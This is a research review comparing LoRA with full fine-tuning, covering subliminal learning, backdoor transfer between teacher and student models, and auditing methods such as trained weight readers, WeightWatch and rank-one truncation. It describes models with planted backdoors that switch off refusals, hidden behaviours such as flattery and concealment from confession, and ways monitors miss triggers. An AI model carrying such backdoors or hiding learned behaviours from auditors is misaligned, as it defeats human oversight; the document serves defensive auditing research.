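Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on code and maths and found that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning. After 20 billion tokens of Python, the best LoRA model solved 22.4% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3%. Full fine-tuning had already reached 21.8% after 4 billion tokens. With a much smaller training set of coding instructions, the gap depended on LoRA's rank. LoRA scored 35.8% at rank 16, 41.7% at rank 64 and 49.8% at rank 256, compared with 49.7% for full fine-tuning.

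The AI company Thinking Machines looked for the conditions under which the gap closes in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). Its researchers trained Llama and Qwen models at ranks from 1 to 512, tuned the learning rate for each setting, and mostly compared losses instead of benchmark scores. On instruction and reasoning datasets of ordinary size, high-rank LoRA learned about as fast as full fine-tuning and reached about the same loss. This required several things:

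- The adapters have to cover all the layers, especially the MLP matrices. Attention-only adapters of rank 256 did worse than MLP-only adapters of rank 128, which have about as many parameters.
- The adapter needs enough parameters for what the data teaches. Low-rank adapters kept up at first and fell behind once they ran out of capacity.
- The batches (the groups of examples that training processes at each step) can't be too large. A higher rank did not fix this.
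- The learning rate should be about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning.

The capacity condition is hard to apply in advance. Thinking Machines suggests allowing roughly one bit of capacity per token of data, and cites an estimate that networks can store two bits per parameter. By these estimates, a rank-16 adapter for Llama-2-7B, with about 40 million parameters, had just enough capacity for the 73 million tokens of coding instructions that Biderman and colleagues used, but it scored 14 points below full fine-tuning.

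Reinforcement learning needs much less capacity, since each attempt yields at most one bit of information. One maths experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, which yields at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-one adapter for the 8-billion-weight Llama model has 3 million parameters. Rank-one LoRA matched the score of full fine-tuning. On a larger maths dataset, models trained with the two methods also behaved similarly, backtracking and checking their own work.

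### The gap of 0.7 to 1.9 points

*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) cites a smaller gap of 0.7 to 1.9 points in favour of full fine-tuning on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this gap in *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning* by training RoBERTa-base with each method 10 or 20 times on each of 12 tasks and averaging the scores.

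| Training examples | Tasks | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 3 | 62.7 | 70.6 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 5 | 79.8 | 77.9 |
| Over 10,000 | 4 | 91.3 | 90.6 |

Later citations tend to omit LoRA's 8-point lead on the smallest datasets. Over all 12 tasks, LoRA was ahead by about a point. The 1.9-point deficit comes from three of the five medium-sized tasks, and on two of these LoRA's scores had standard deviations of 6.7 and 7.9 points between runs. Some of the deficit may therefore come from bad runs.

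Chen and colleagues also criticised earlier studies of other parameter-efficient tuning methods for using the same data to decide when to stop training and to report results, which inflates the scores. They noted that LoRA's inventors had used separate data for each.

A badly chosen learning rate can produce a gap of about this size. Alderete and colleagues trained two 400-million-parameter models to label prompts as safe or unsafe, with 15 runs per method. One was an encoder, which reads the whole prompt at once, and the other was a decoder, which processes text from left to right as chatbots do. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2.1 points on the encoder and by about 2.7 on the decoder. The researchers then tried six rates for each method on the encoder, and a quarter of the conventional rate worked best for both. Full fine-tuning barely changed, at 84.1%, but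 LoRA rose to 84.4%. The difference was well within the two-point margin they had set in advance for equivalence.

### Equal scores, different answers

Alderete and colleagues also trained the decoder to add a one-sentence reason after its verdict. The two methods then scored almost the same even at conventional learning rates, with 82.7% for LoRA and 82.6% for full fine-tuning. But on harmless prompts that look harmful, the LoRA models flagged 29% as unsafe, while the fully fine-tuned models flagged 34%. On toxic prompts, the LoRA models flagged 88% and the fully fine-tuned models flagged 93%. The fully fine-tuned models seem to have been more likely to flag anything suspicious, which made them more accurate on the toxic prompts and less accurate on the harmless ones.

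Irrelevant changes to the input can also affect the two methods differently. In the decoders trained without reasons, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 2.8 points on one version of the task, but it led by 2.9 points when the test prompts were in capital letters. On the encoder, capital letters widened full fine-tuning's lead by 4.2 points.

Biderman and colleagues' rank-256 LoRA coding model had the same HumanEval score as the fully fine-tuned model, but the two wrote different programs. The fully fine-tuned model tended to produce a limited set of solutions, while LoRA models produced a wider range, more like the original model's. When the researchers sampled more randomly and gave each model several attempts per problem, full fine-tuning did better with fewer than 64 attempts, and the two were equal beyond that.

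The rank-256 coding model had also forgotten less than the fully fine-tuned one, consistent with the results in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*. But when the models were trained on maths instructions, the difference was much smaller. After the longest training, rank-256 LoRA averaged 56.7% on three tests of common sense and science, and full fine-tuning averaged 55.9%. A researcher who studies a LoRA model in place of a full fine-tune therefore can't assume that the full fine-tune has forgotten a fixed amount more.

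### Simple features and familiar ones

A workshop study, *On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* (2026), reports that full fine-tuning has a strong bias towards simple features, whatever the task, while LoRA favours features that were already common in the pre-training data. The study calls LoRA's preference a similarity bias.

Suppose every favourable review in a set of film reviews has a warm tone and contains a rare symbol that the website adds to high ratings. A model could classify these reviews perfectly using either clue. If the study is right, full fine-tuning may lead the model to rely on the symbol because it is simple, while LoRA may lead it to rely on tone because tone is common in pre-training text. Testing the model on a hostile review with the symbol could reveal which clue it uses, but more reviews from the same website could not. Many real features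 are both simple and common, so the two biases don't always predict a difference between the methods.

LoRA can also create new directions in a model, not just reshape existing ones. Wang, He and Ling (2026), in *From Behavior to Geometry*, studied models that had to work out which sense of an ambiguous word a sentence uses, such as a river bank or a savings bank. They found that LoRA created new directions that separate the senses, in the middle layers and at the tokens that matter most for the task. They think this explains why LoRA-tuned models do well on the kind of text they trained on but transfer poorly to other kinds.

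The two findings are compatible if LoRA builds new directions from features the model already has. For example, if a model has separate directions for rivers and money, the difference between them is a new direction that uses only existing information. However, the word-sense result concerns LoRA, and full fine-tuning might also create such directions.

### A preference for wolves

Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025, is the clearest example of the two methods producing different behaviour from the same data. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves a particular animal and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers, then fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the "student", on the remaining replies. The student often comes to favour the same animal.

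In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated this mainly with Qwen2.5-7B, using 10,000 number lists per dataset and usually six datasets per animal. They asked each student 50 questions about its preferences, 100 times each. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. The students of a wolf-loving teacher gave these results:

| LoRA rank | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
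|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with "wolf" (%, rounded) | 1 | 1 | 9 | 21 | 22 | 50 | 46 | 37 | 22 | 10 |

The percentages rise and then fall as rank increases, and at the lowest ranks the students mentioned wolves less than the original model did. The effect peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and did not appear for dolphins at any rank. It disappeared under full fine-tuning.

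The result also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation. Qwen's default prompt identifies the model as Qwen. A rank-32 student trained with that prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with it, but in only 12.9% when the system prompt was empty. A rank-8 student trained with a prompt that identified it as ChatGPT reached 97.9% with the same prompt and 0.9% with the Qwen one.

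For cats and eagles, Nief and colleagues then switched the adapters on only at the word "Qwen" in the default prompt, which recovered most of the effect. Switching them on everywhere else removed it. The adapters therefore responded to a word unrelated to animals. A label based on what activates such an update might well be "the word Qwen", which would be accurate but would not describe the behaviour.

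The update is also simple in that, at ranks below 64, keeping only the largest singular component of ΔW in each adapted matrix recovered most of the effect. This test shows where the preference is, but not why learning to predict numbers put it there.

### Why the inverted U disappeared

Five months later, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) attributed the inverted U to the learning rate. Nief and colleagues had used one rate for every rank, but low ranks needed a much higher one. Feng and colleagues also got the inverted U with the shared rate, but when they tuned the rate for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank one and fell steadily up to rank 256. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-one student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

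Full fine-tuning also transmitted the preference when there was enough data. With 500,000 lists, fully fine-tuned students strongly preferred cats, and so did LoRA students at every rank tested. Fully fine-tuned students needed a million lists to develop a preference for dogs. Even 40 passes over 10,000 lists left high-rank students with a weaker preference than two passes over 25,800 lists produced.

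Feng and colleagues attribute this to the number of ways a model can fit the data. A model with many free parameters can memorise a small set of number lists one by one. A restricted model, or one with far more lists to learn, does better by copying the teacher's preference, the simple cause behind all the lists. If so, other restrictions should have the same effect as low rank, and they do. At rank 128, a student trained on 10,000 lists showed no preference for cats, but adding a penalty on large weights raised its preference for cats to about 80%.

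Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the strongest preference, but someone training a model for ordinary use would more likely choose the rate at which the model best predicts new examples. When they did this, the effect still declined with rank for cats and dolphins, but preferences for owls and dogs barely transferred at any rank.

Other experiments also count against calling the phenomenon a LoRA artifact:

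- In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), Morgulis and Hewitt gave the teacher its preference with a steering vector instead of a prompt, and the preference transferred under full fine-tuning.
- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that fully fine-tuned students can also pick up a teacher's steering vector, though more weakly and less consistently.
- *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) tested students built on Qwen3-VL, a model that also handles images. Training made the teacher's preferred answer about 48 times more likely at rank 8 and 31 times at rank 256. Fully fine-tuned students of a cat-loving teacher still generated cats more often than the original model did.

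LoRA is not necessary for subliminal learning, but on a dataset of ordinary size it can make the difference between a strong preference and none. This difference can remain even when both methods fit the teacher equally well. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues used a teacher with a backdoor that made it answer in French when a question contained a woman's name. They trained students to match the teacher's predictions on number sequences. The backdoor transferred best at ranks 3 to 8. Full fine-tuning matched the teacher's predictions as well as LoRA did, but it didn't transfer the backdoor at any learning rate. The full fine-tuning result comes from a single run per setting, but a failure like this would mislead someone studying one kind of model as a stand-in for the other.

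LoRA and full fine-tuning can both transmit a preference, but they store it differently. A rank-8 LoRA student of a teacher with a preference for owls named the owl 100% of the time, and 99% when only the strongest singular component of each matrix's update was kept. A fully fine-tuned student, trained on a million lists, named it 86% of the time, but only 2% with the strongest component and 19% with the strongest eight. When Feng and colleagues scaled up the strongest component roughly tenfold, to the size of the whole update, the rate rose from 2% to 52%. The strongest component therefore did carry the preference, but at its trained size it was too weak to produce the behaviour alone.

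### Seven times less movement

The size of the weight change can differ as well as its shape. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared models after reinforcement learning on maths and found that LoRA had changed the weights about one-seventh as much as full fine-tuning, relative to the size of the original weights. LoRA did not change the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, or the output layer, which turns vectors back into token probabilities, because the adapters did not cover them.

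The two models behind the factor of seven differed in more than the fine-tuning method. The LoRA model had 32 billion weights and was trained for 100 steps, while the fully fine-tuned one had 14 billion weights and was trained for 200 steps. Longer training alone could account for part of the difference.

Verma also found that full fine-tuning lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 45.8% to 22.2% when the model reasoned at length before answering. A LoRA model of the same size scored 46.7%, about the same as the original. The drop is much larger than the variation between repeated tests, but the LoRA model was again trained for only half as many steps.

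Verma attributes the loss to changes in the embedding and output layers, which supposedly hold the ability to reason at length. The measurements give this little support, since relative to layer size, full fine-tuning changed those layers less than half as much as the MLP layers. Someone could test this by restoring the original embedding and output layers in the damaged model and seeing whether its score recovers. Thinking Machines saw no such collapse in its reinforcement learning experiments, so full fine-tuning doesn't always cause one.

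### Inferring from a stand-in

A LoRA fine-tune used in place of a full fine-tune can show that certain training data can produce a behaviour, and that a low-rank change to the weights is enough. Anything it suggests about a full fine-tune on the same data is a hypothesis, and the first thing to check is whether the full fine-tune has the behaviour at all. Turner and colleagues found emergent misalignment after full fine-tuning as well as with LoRA. The French backdoor appears in the LoRA student but not in the fully fine-tuned one, so a detailed analysis of the LoRA student would explain a behaviour that the fully fine-tuned student doesn't have.

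The comparison is only fair if both models fit the training task about equally well, at learning rates chosen by the same procedure. Training the stand-in at several ranks and on different amounts of data would also help test whether the behaviour depends on these settings. If it does, an explanation based on one adapter may not apply to another, let alone to a full fine-tune. The test prompts should include subjects outside the training task and different system prompts, since the wolf experiments show that a behaviour can easily disappear when the prompt changes.

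Similar behaviour still doesn't show that the two models work the same way. A researcher who thinks a direction in the adapter causes the behaviour can add that direction to the fully fine-tuned model's activations, or remove it from them, and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that signs of the training topic were detectable after both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and were slightly stronger after full fine-tuning. Without a fully fine-tuned model to check, the researcher's conclusions apply only to the LoRA model.

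## The same reading method applied to LoRA and to full fine-tuning

If LoRA updates are easier to read than full ones, a single reading method should do better on them. A "reader" here is any procedure or trained model that takes an update and returns a description of it or a warning about it. A fair comparison needs four things:

- **The same training data.** A fine-tune on one narrow subject is probably easier to identify than a fine-tune on many, whichever weights may change.
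- **The same behaviour at equal strength.** The French backdoor appeared in LoRA students but not in fully fine-tuned ones, so a reader that found no trace of it in the full update would be right. A behaviour that is merely weaker is also harder to find.
- **The same reader.** This rules out labelling read directions one by one, as Ward and colleagues did, because a full update can have thousands of them in every matrix.
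- **A reader that did not learn from only one kind of update.** A model trained to describe LoRA updates may fail on full ones because they are unfamiliar, even if they contain just as much information.

### Training a model to describe its own update

Goel and colleagues' Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT) comes closest to meeting these conditions. They first trained a rank-one LoRA for each of 4,760 topics, from the NBA to the Möbius strip. Each resulting model works its topic into its answers if the prompt starts with a particular three-digit code. A penalty in training keeps the model close to the original when the prompt lacks the right code.

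The reader is an additional LoRA adapter of rank 16. Goel and colleagues add it to a fine-tuned model, ask the combined model what topic it was trained on, and adjust only the reader until the answer is right. They trained one reader on 4,660 of the fine-tuned models and tested it on the other 100, whose topics did not appear in the reader's training. The reader runs inside the fine-tuned model rather than receiving ΔW as a list of numbers, and it may work by triggering a version of the hidden behaviour without the code. Goel and colleagues leave open whether it responds mainly to the weights or to the activations those weights produce.

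They then retrained the 100 test models at higher LoRA ranks and with full fine-tuning, and used the same reader on all of them. A language model scored each answer from 1 (unrelated to the true topic) to 5 (nearly identical). The table also gives two checks that include the secret code but don't use the reader. In one, the fine-tuned model is asked the direct question about its training. In the other, it answers 20 ordinary questions and a separate model guesses the topic from its answers.

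| Update | Qwen3-4B: reader | Direct question + code | 20 questions + code | Gemma3-4B: reader | Direct question + code | 20 questions + code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 4.76 | 3.28 | 4.73 | 4.82 | 4.09 | 4.62 |
| Rank 2 | 4.54 | 3.67 | 4.70 | 4.80 | 3.84 | 4.64 |
| Rank 4 | 4.77 | 3.67 | 4.67 | 4.83 | 4.06 | 4.73 |
| Rank 8 | 4.67 | 3.61 | 4.71 | 4.88 | 4.10 | 4.60 |
| Rank 16 | 4.72 | 3.62 | 4.70 | 4.88 | 4.20 | 4.68 |
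| Rank 32 | 4.74 | 3.71 | 4.66 | 4.82 | 4.11 | 4.66 |
| Rank 64 | 4.79 | 3.62 | 4.66 | 4.88 | 3.93 | 4.72 |
| Full | 2.75 | 1.88 | 4.53 | 4.58 | 3.26 | 4.68 |

The reader was trained only on rank-one updates but did just as well at rank 64. On updates from full fine-tuning, its score fell sharply for Qwen and only slightly for Gemma. Of the 100 Qwen answers, 31 got the top score and 43 got the bottom one. The Qwen average of 2.75 was still far above the 1.39 achieved by asking the same models 20 questions without the code.

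The reader's score may have fallen more in Qwen because full fine-tuning produced a weaker behaviour there, rather than because full updates are harder to read. Twenty questions with the code still revealed the topic after full fine-tuning, but that check gives the guesser 20 chances, so it would miss a substantial weakening. The direct question gives only one chance, and its score fell from 3.62 at rank 64 to 1.88 with full fine-tuning in Qwen, compared with 3.93 to 3.26 in Gemma. The behaviour therefore seems to have weakened most in the model where the reader's score fell most. The reader also uses the direct question, so it may have less to amplify in a model that rarely brings up its topic in reply.

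The training settings could account for some of the weakening. Goel and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 for LoRA and 0.00001 for full fine-tuning. A lower rate is normal for full fine-tuning, but models may not learn the habit equally well at these two rates. A simple check would be to train the full models until they match the LoRA models on the direct question.

DIT compares LoRA and full fine-tuning with the same data and the same reader, but probably not at equal strength, and its reader was trained only on LoRA.

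### How much depends on the reader's training

Goel and colleagues tested whether the reader was too small by varying its rank from 1 to 128. Its performance on full updates improved up to rank 16 and then levelled off, so enlarging the reader beyond that evidently doesn't help if the training data stays the same.

The reader for hidden topics was nearly useless on another set of LoRA updates, which taught models about a news event. In Qwen, it scored 1.25 on these updates, while a reader trained on news updates scored 4.22. Switching to a new kind of behaviour therefore reduced the reader's performance more than switching from LoRA to full fine-tuning did.

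Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found in *WaXup* that DIT readers are also sensitive to how the models they inspect were trained. Changing the learning rate or the number of passes over the data lowered the readers' scores, even though every update was still a LoRA. They address this by averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models and training the reader to describe both behaviours, which gives it more varied examples without fine-tuning more models.

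They also trained ordinary DIT readers on LoRAs of different ranks. The updates came from nearly a thousand language tasks, such as translation and classification. The scores again run from 1 to 5.

| Updates in the reader's training | Tested on rank 1 | Tested on rank 16 | Tested on rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 3.95 | 3.87 | 3.89 |
| Rank 64 | 4.53 | 4.62 | 4.60 |

Changing the rank of the updates the reader was trained on made a difference of 0.6 to 0.75, compared with less than 0.1 for changing the rank of the update being read. A reader trained on rank-64 updates read even rank-one updates better than a reader trained on rank-one updates did. The test was fairly easy, because the reader had trained on different examples of every test task and only had to recognise the task. But if the rank of the training updates matters this much within LoRA, some of Qwen's drop on full updates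 could easily come from the reader never having trained on one.

### Turning an adapter into input tokens

*LoRAcles* (2026) introduces readers that take the weights as input. The researchers fine-tuned LoRAs on small sets of documents of the kind used in pre-training, then trained a language model to answer questions about the documents from the LoRA weights alone. This training is self-supervised, so nobody has to design a hidden behaviour for each example. They used this method on Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B, with up to 100,000 LoRAs.

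A model card from the project by ceselder, in *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)*, describes how one version for Qwen3-14B converts an adapter into input:

1. Compute the SVD of the update to each adapted matrix and keep the K strongest pieces.
2. Take one direction from each piece. Every direction has 5,120 numbers, the width of the model's residual stream.
3. Insert the directions into a copy of Qwen3-14B at an early layer, as if each were the activation of a token.
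4. Ask what the adapter does. A rank-256 adapter, trained for this purpose, helps the copy to answer.

Each layer contributes seven directions per unit of K, so 40 layers with K = 32 give 8,960 input tokens. The directions come from the SVD, so they don't depend on the arbitrary choice of B and A. Han and colleagues use their standard form to avoid the same dependence.

This version was trained on 25,000 LoRAs with ranks from 1 to 32. An earlier version used the ordinary α/r scaling and got nothing right in the main test. According to ceselder, the sizes of the directions had varied 32-fold between ranks, and the reader never learned to use them. Dividing α by √r instead of r fixed this. Since a scaling convention can make a reader fail, a reader could also fail on full fine-tuning updates for reasons unrelated to their contents.

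The test was AuditBench, a set of 56 Qwen3-14B models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or opposing AI regulation. The models were also trained not to confess. The reader gave six answers about each model, and at least one was right for 27 of the 56 models (48.2%). Only 13.1% of individual answers were right. An auditor would therefore have about an even chance of getting a correct answer, usually along with several wrong ones. *LoRAcles* warns that its readers are prone to hallucination.

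Even the 48.2% rate is somewhat inflated, because it comes from the checkpoint that did best on AuditBench. A second evaluation of the same checkpoint, also with K = 32, gave 35.7%. In that series, the rate was only 8.9% when the reader received just the strongest piece of each update, so most of the information it could use was in the weaker pieces.

All 56 AuditBench models are LoRA fine-tunes, so none of these figures compares the two methods. *LoRAcles* reports that its readers can describe some learned behaviours from the weights of a full fine-tune. A reader trained on LoRAs can therefore sometimes transfer to full fine-tunes, but we can't tell how much is lost without a matched LoRA for comparison. Some loss seems likely, because 32 pieces can describe a rank-32 update completely but may leave out most of a full update. The readers also detect only the most salient changes, which limits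 their use beyond narrow fine-tunes of either kind.

### Monitoring the strongest directions

The reader's training can't favour LoRA if there is no trained reader. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, introduced a method of this kind, called WeightWatch, which needs only the original and fine-tuned weights:

1. For the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream (attention output and MLP down-projection), compute the SVD of ΔW and keep the 20 strongest output directions.
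2. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the activations at any token.
3. Flag any new input that falls outside one of these ranges.

If n − 1 ordinary inputs set the range for each of t directions, the chance that a new ordinary input causes at least one false alarm is at most about 2t/n. In each direction, the new input is equally likely to rank anywhere among all n, so it has a 1/n chance of being the highest and a 1/n chance of being the lowest. A 32-layer model gives 1,160 directions, because the method leaves out the last three layers. With 45,000 calibration conversations, the bound is about 5%. The measured false alarm rates in the backdoor tests were below 1%.

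Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on models with a backdoor that switches off their refusals. The LoRA models came from BackdoorLLM, an existing benchmark. They trained the fully fine-tuned models themselves, at first on BackdoorLLM's data and later on a cleaner set of 1,252 examples. The table gives the percentage of triggered inputs that WeightWatch flagged before and after the model answered.

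| Backdoor | LoRA, BackdoorLLM data | Full, BackdoorLLM data | Full, cleaner data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single trigger | 100 / 100 | 82 / 99 | 100 / 100 |
| Two triggers needed together | 100 / 100 | 38 / 56 | 100 / 100 |
| Several triggers | 27 / 67 | 47 / 73 | 93 / 93 |

With BackdoorLLM's data, LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on two of the three backdoors. However, the fully fine-tuned models gave incoherent answers, so they hadn't learned the same behaviour properly. Zhong and Raghunathan blame the dataset's small size and uneven quality. With the cleaner data, LoRA's advantage disappeared and full fine-tuning did at least as well on every backdoor, but this isn't a fair comparison because the data differ.

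Another reason for LoRA's low score in the last row is that the triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations and so widened the normal ranges. When Zhong and Raghunathan retrained the LoRA with rarer triggers, the scores rose to 53% and 70%, close to those of the full models trained on the same benchmark's data.

WeightWatch also flagged 99.7% of triggered prompts in five models backdoored through reinforcement learning. In one of these models, a direction that cleanly separated prompts with and without the trigger was the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so checking only the top direction would have missed it.

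Flagging an unusual input is much easier than describing an update, and a flag gives little information about what the model will do. Training changed how the models processed the trigger before it reliably changed their answers. The backdoors in the full models began to work properly at around step 250, but at step 100 the monitor was already flagging every triggered prompt in the single-trigger and two-trigger models.

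### Reading the updates of released chat models

Zhong and Raghunathan also used WeightWatch to describe updates. They ran a million conversations through the chat versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama, collected the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring conversations for each direction, and had a language model summarise them in at most ten words. The chat models had ordinary commercial or research post-training on many subjects, so their updates are far harder to describe than those of a model with one planted behaviour.

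The summaries showed some real differences between the models. They mentioned emoji for 26 of Qwen's directions, two of Llama's and one of OLMo's. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The method correctly identified Qwen as the most frequent emoji user, but it did not show that OLMo uses emoji about four times as often as Llama.

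OLMo's training data is public, which allows a stricter check. Political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the examples but appeared in none of the summaries. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training on some data about a subject need not change the model's behaviour. That is plausible, but it makes the method hard to test, because a subject's absence from the summaries could mean either that training had no effect or that the method missed the effect. At best, WeightWatch gives a partial list of what training emphasised, much like the salient changes that *LoRAcles* can report.

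### Truncating the update to rank one

Another method that needs no trained reader is to keep only the strongest singular component of ΔW in each matrix and then question the simplified model. The hope is that this component encodes the hidden behaviour, while the discarded ones encode what the model learned about concealing it.

Researchers tried this on all 56 AuditBench models. They asked each truncated model 15 questions designed to elicit a confession, then gave the answers to GPT-5 and let it make ten guesses at the behaviour the model had learned. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right. The success rates were 85% to 98% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and 18% to 38% for models that had learned it from example conversations.

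The gap may come from differences in what the models can say about themselves. Before the training against confession, models of the first kind confessed 59% of the time and models of the second kind 10.5%. Removing the concealment can't make a model confess if it couldn't do so before. The adapters also differ in how concentrated their updates are. Most matrices in the document-trained adapters have a stable rank between 1 and 2, so the strongest component holds much of the update. This is less true of the adapters trained on conversations. The researchers say they haven't verified their account of what each component does.

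The method is also better suited to models trained for a single behaviour. Rank-one truncation revealed none of the 52 reward-model biases that one model was trained to exploit, and keeping two or three components revealed only three of them.

None of these experiments truncated a full fine-tune, but Feng and colleagues did something similar to student models that had learned to prefer owls. The LoRA student kept its preference, while the fully fine-tuned student's preference nearly vanished until they scaled up the remaining part of the update. An auditor who truncates a full update should therefore rescale the remainder before questioning the model, or the behaviour may be too weak to notice. The students were trained on different amounts of data, so even this comparison is not perfectly matched.

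Full fine-tuning doesn't always spread a behaviour out like this. Reinforcement learning, for example, can concentrate most of a reasoning gain in the update's strongest components. An update's concentration seems to depend on what the model learned and how it learned it, as well as on whether the training used LoRA.

### Readers of activations

Researchers can also compute the difference between the base and fine-tuned models' activations on the same text, and the computation is the same for LoRA and full fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found traces this way that were, if anything, stronger after full fine-tuning. If low rank made an update's effects more visible, we would expect stronger traces after LoRA.

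*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the original model can describe such differences. The study fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on general instructions with LoRAs of rank 4 to 32, then passed the differences through Gemma Scope, a published set of SAEs for the original model. Across all layers and ranks, the error was 1.13 to 2.46 times the length of the difference. An SAE that always output zero would have scored 1. New SAEs trained on the differences had errors of 0.34 to 0.65.

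Prasanth K concludes that LoRA adds features that the original model's SAEs don't capture, which could leave a gap in safety monitoring. But the test gives the SAE only the difference between the activations with and without the adapter, and this would give a poor result even if the adapter used only familiar features. Suppose an SAE feature switches on only above a value of 5. If the original activation is 10 and the adapter adds 2, the SAE correctly reads 10 before and 12 after. If it is given only the difference of 2, the feature stays off. The SAE also adds a constant offset suited to complete activations, not differences. A fairer test would pass the activations from before and after through the SAE separately and compare the results, as the study that found the "toxic persona" feature did.

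The study's other main evidence is that the new SAEs' features hardly resemble the old ones. On average, each new feature's closest match among the 16,384 old ones had a cosine similarity of about 0.071. The best of 16,384 random matches in 3,584 dimensions would be about 0.067, so the new features are about as close to the old ones as random directions are. Prasanth K instead compares the result with about zero, the expected value for a single random pair. The low similarity could mean that the adapter writes in entirely new directions, or that many of the new features never moved far from their random starting values, since the new SAEs were trained on activations from only 2,000 texts.

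The study includes no full fine-tune, so whichever explanation is right, it can't show that the problem is specific to LoRA.

### What could explain an advantage for LoRA

Any advantage LoRA has may come from low rank itself. DIT's scores stayed flat from rank 1 to rank 64, which is evidence against a simple version of this explanation. But a rank-64 adapter may still put most of its strength into a few directions, so the result doesn't cover updates spread over hundreds. Low rank matters most for methods that keep only a few components, such as truncation and the LoRAcle readers, because they can lose a large part of a full update before reading it. It matters much less for a method like WeightWatch, which needs only one of its many directions to react.

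Narrow training data explains much of the success on both kinds of update. Most of the impressive results come from models with one planted habit, and performance dropped when there were 52 biases to find or when the model had been through general post-training. Since people often use LoRA for small, narrow datasets and full fine-tuning for large, varied ones, LoRA updates could seem easier to read even if the fine-tuning method made no difference. But narrow data can't explain DIT's drop on Qwen, where the LoRA and fully fine-tuned models trained on the same topics.

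The more likely causes of that drop are a weaker behaviour and a reader built for LoRA. Neither alone explains the contrast with Gemma, whose reader was also trained only on rank-one updates. A LoRA-trained reader may be able to interpret unfamiliar updates when the behaviour is strong but not when it is weak.

Researchers could separate these causes by training a DIT reader on full updates as well as LoRA ones. Full updates are less practical to work with, because each update to Qwen3-4B's four billion weights takes up about 8 gigabytes, while a rank-one LoRA takes very little space and trains in about 29 seconds on one high-end GPU. But the experiment wouldn't need 4,660 full updates. Goel and colleagues' reader scored 4.17 on LoRA updates after training on only 291, and 291 full updates would fit in about 2.3 terabytes. If a reader trained on both kinds still did worse on full updates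 when tested on behaviours of matched strength, that would be much better evidence that LoRA makes an update easier to read.
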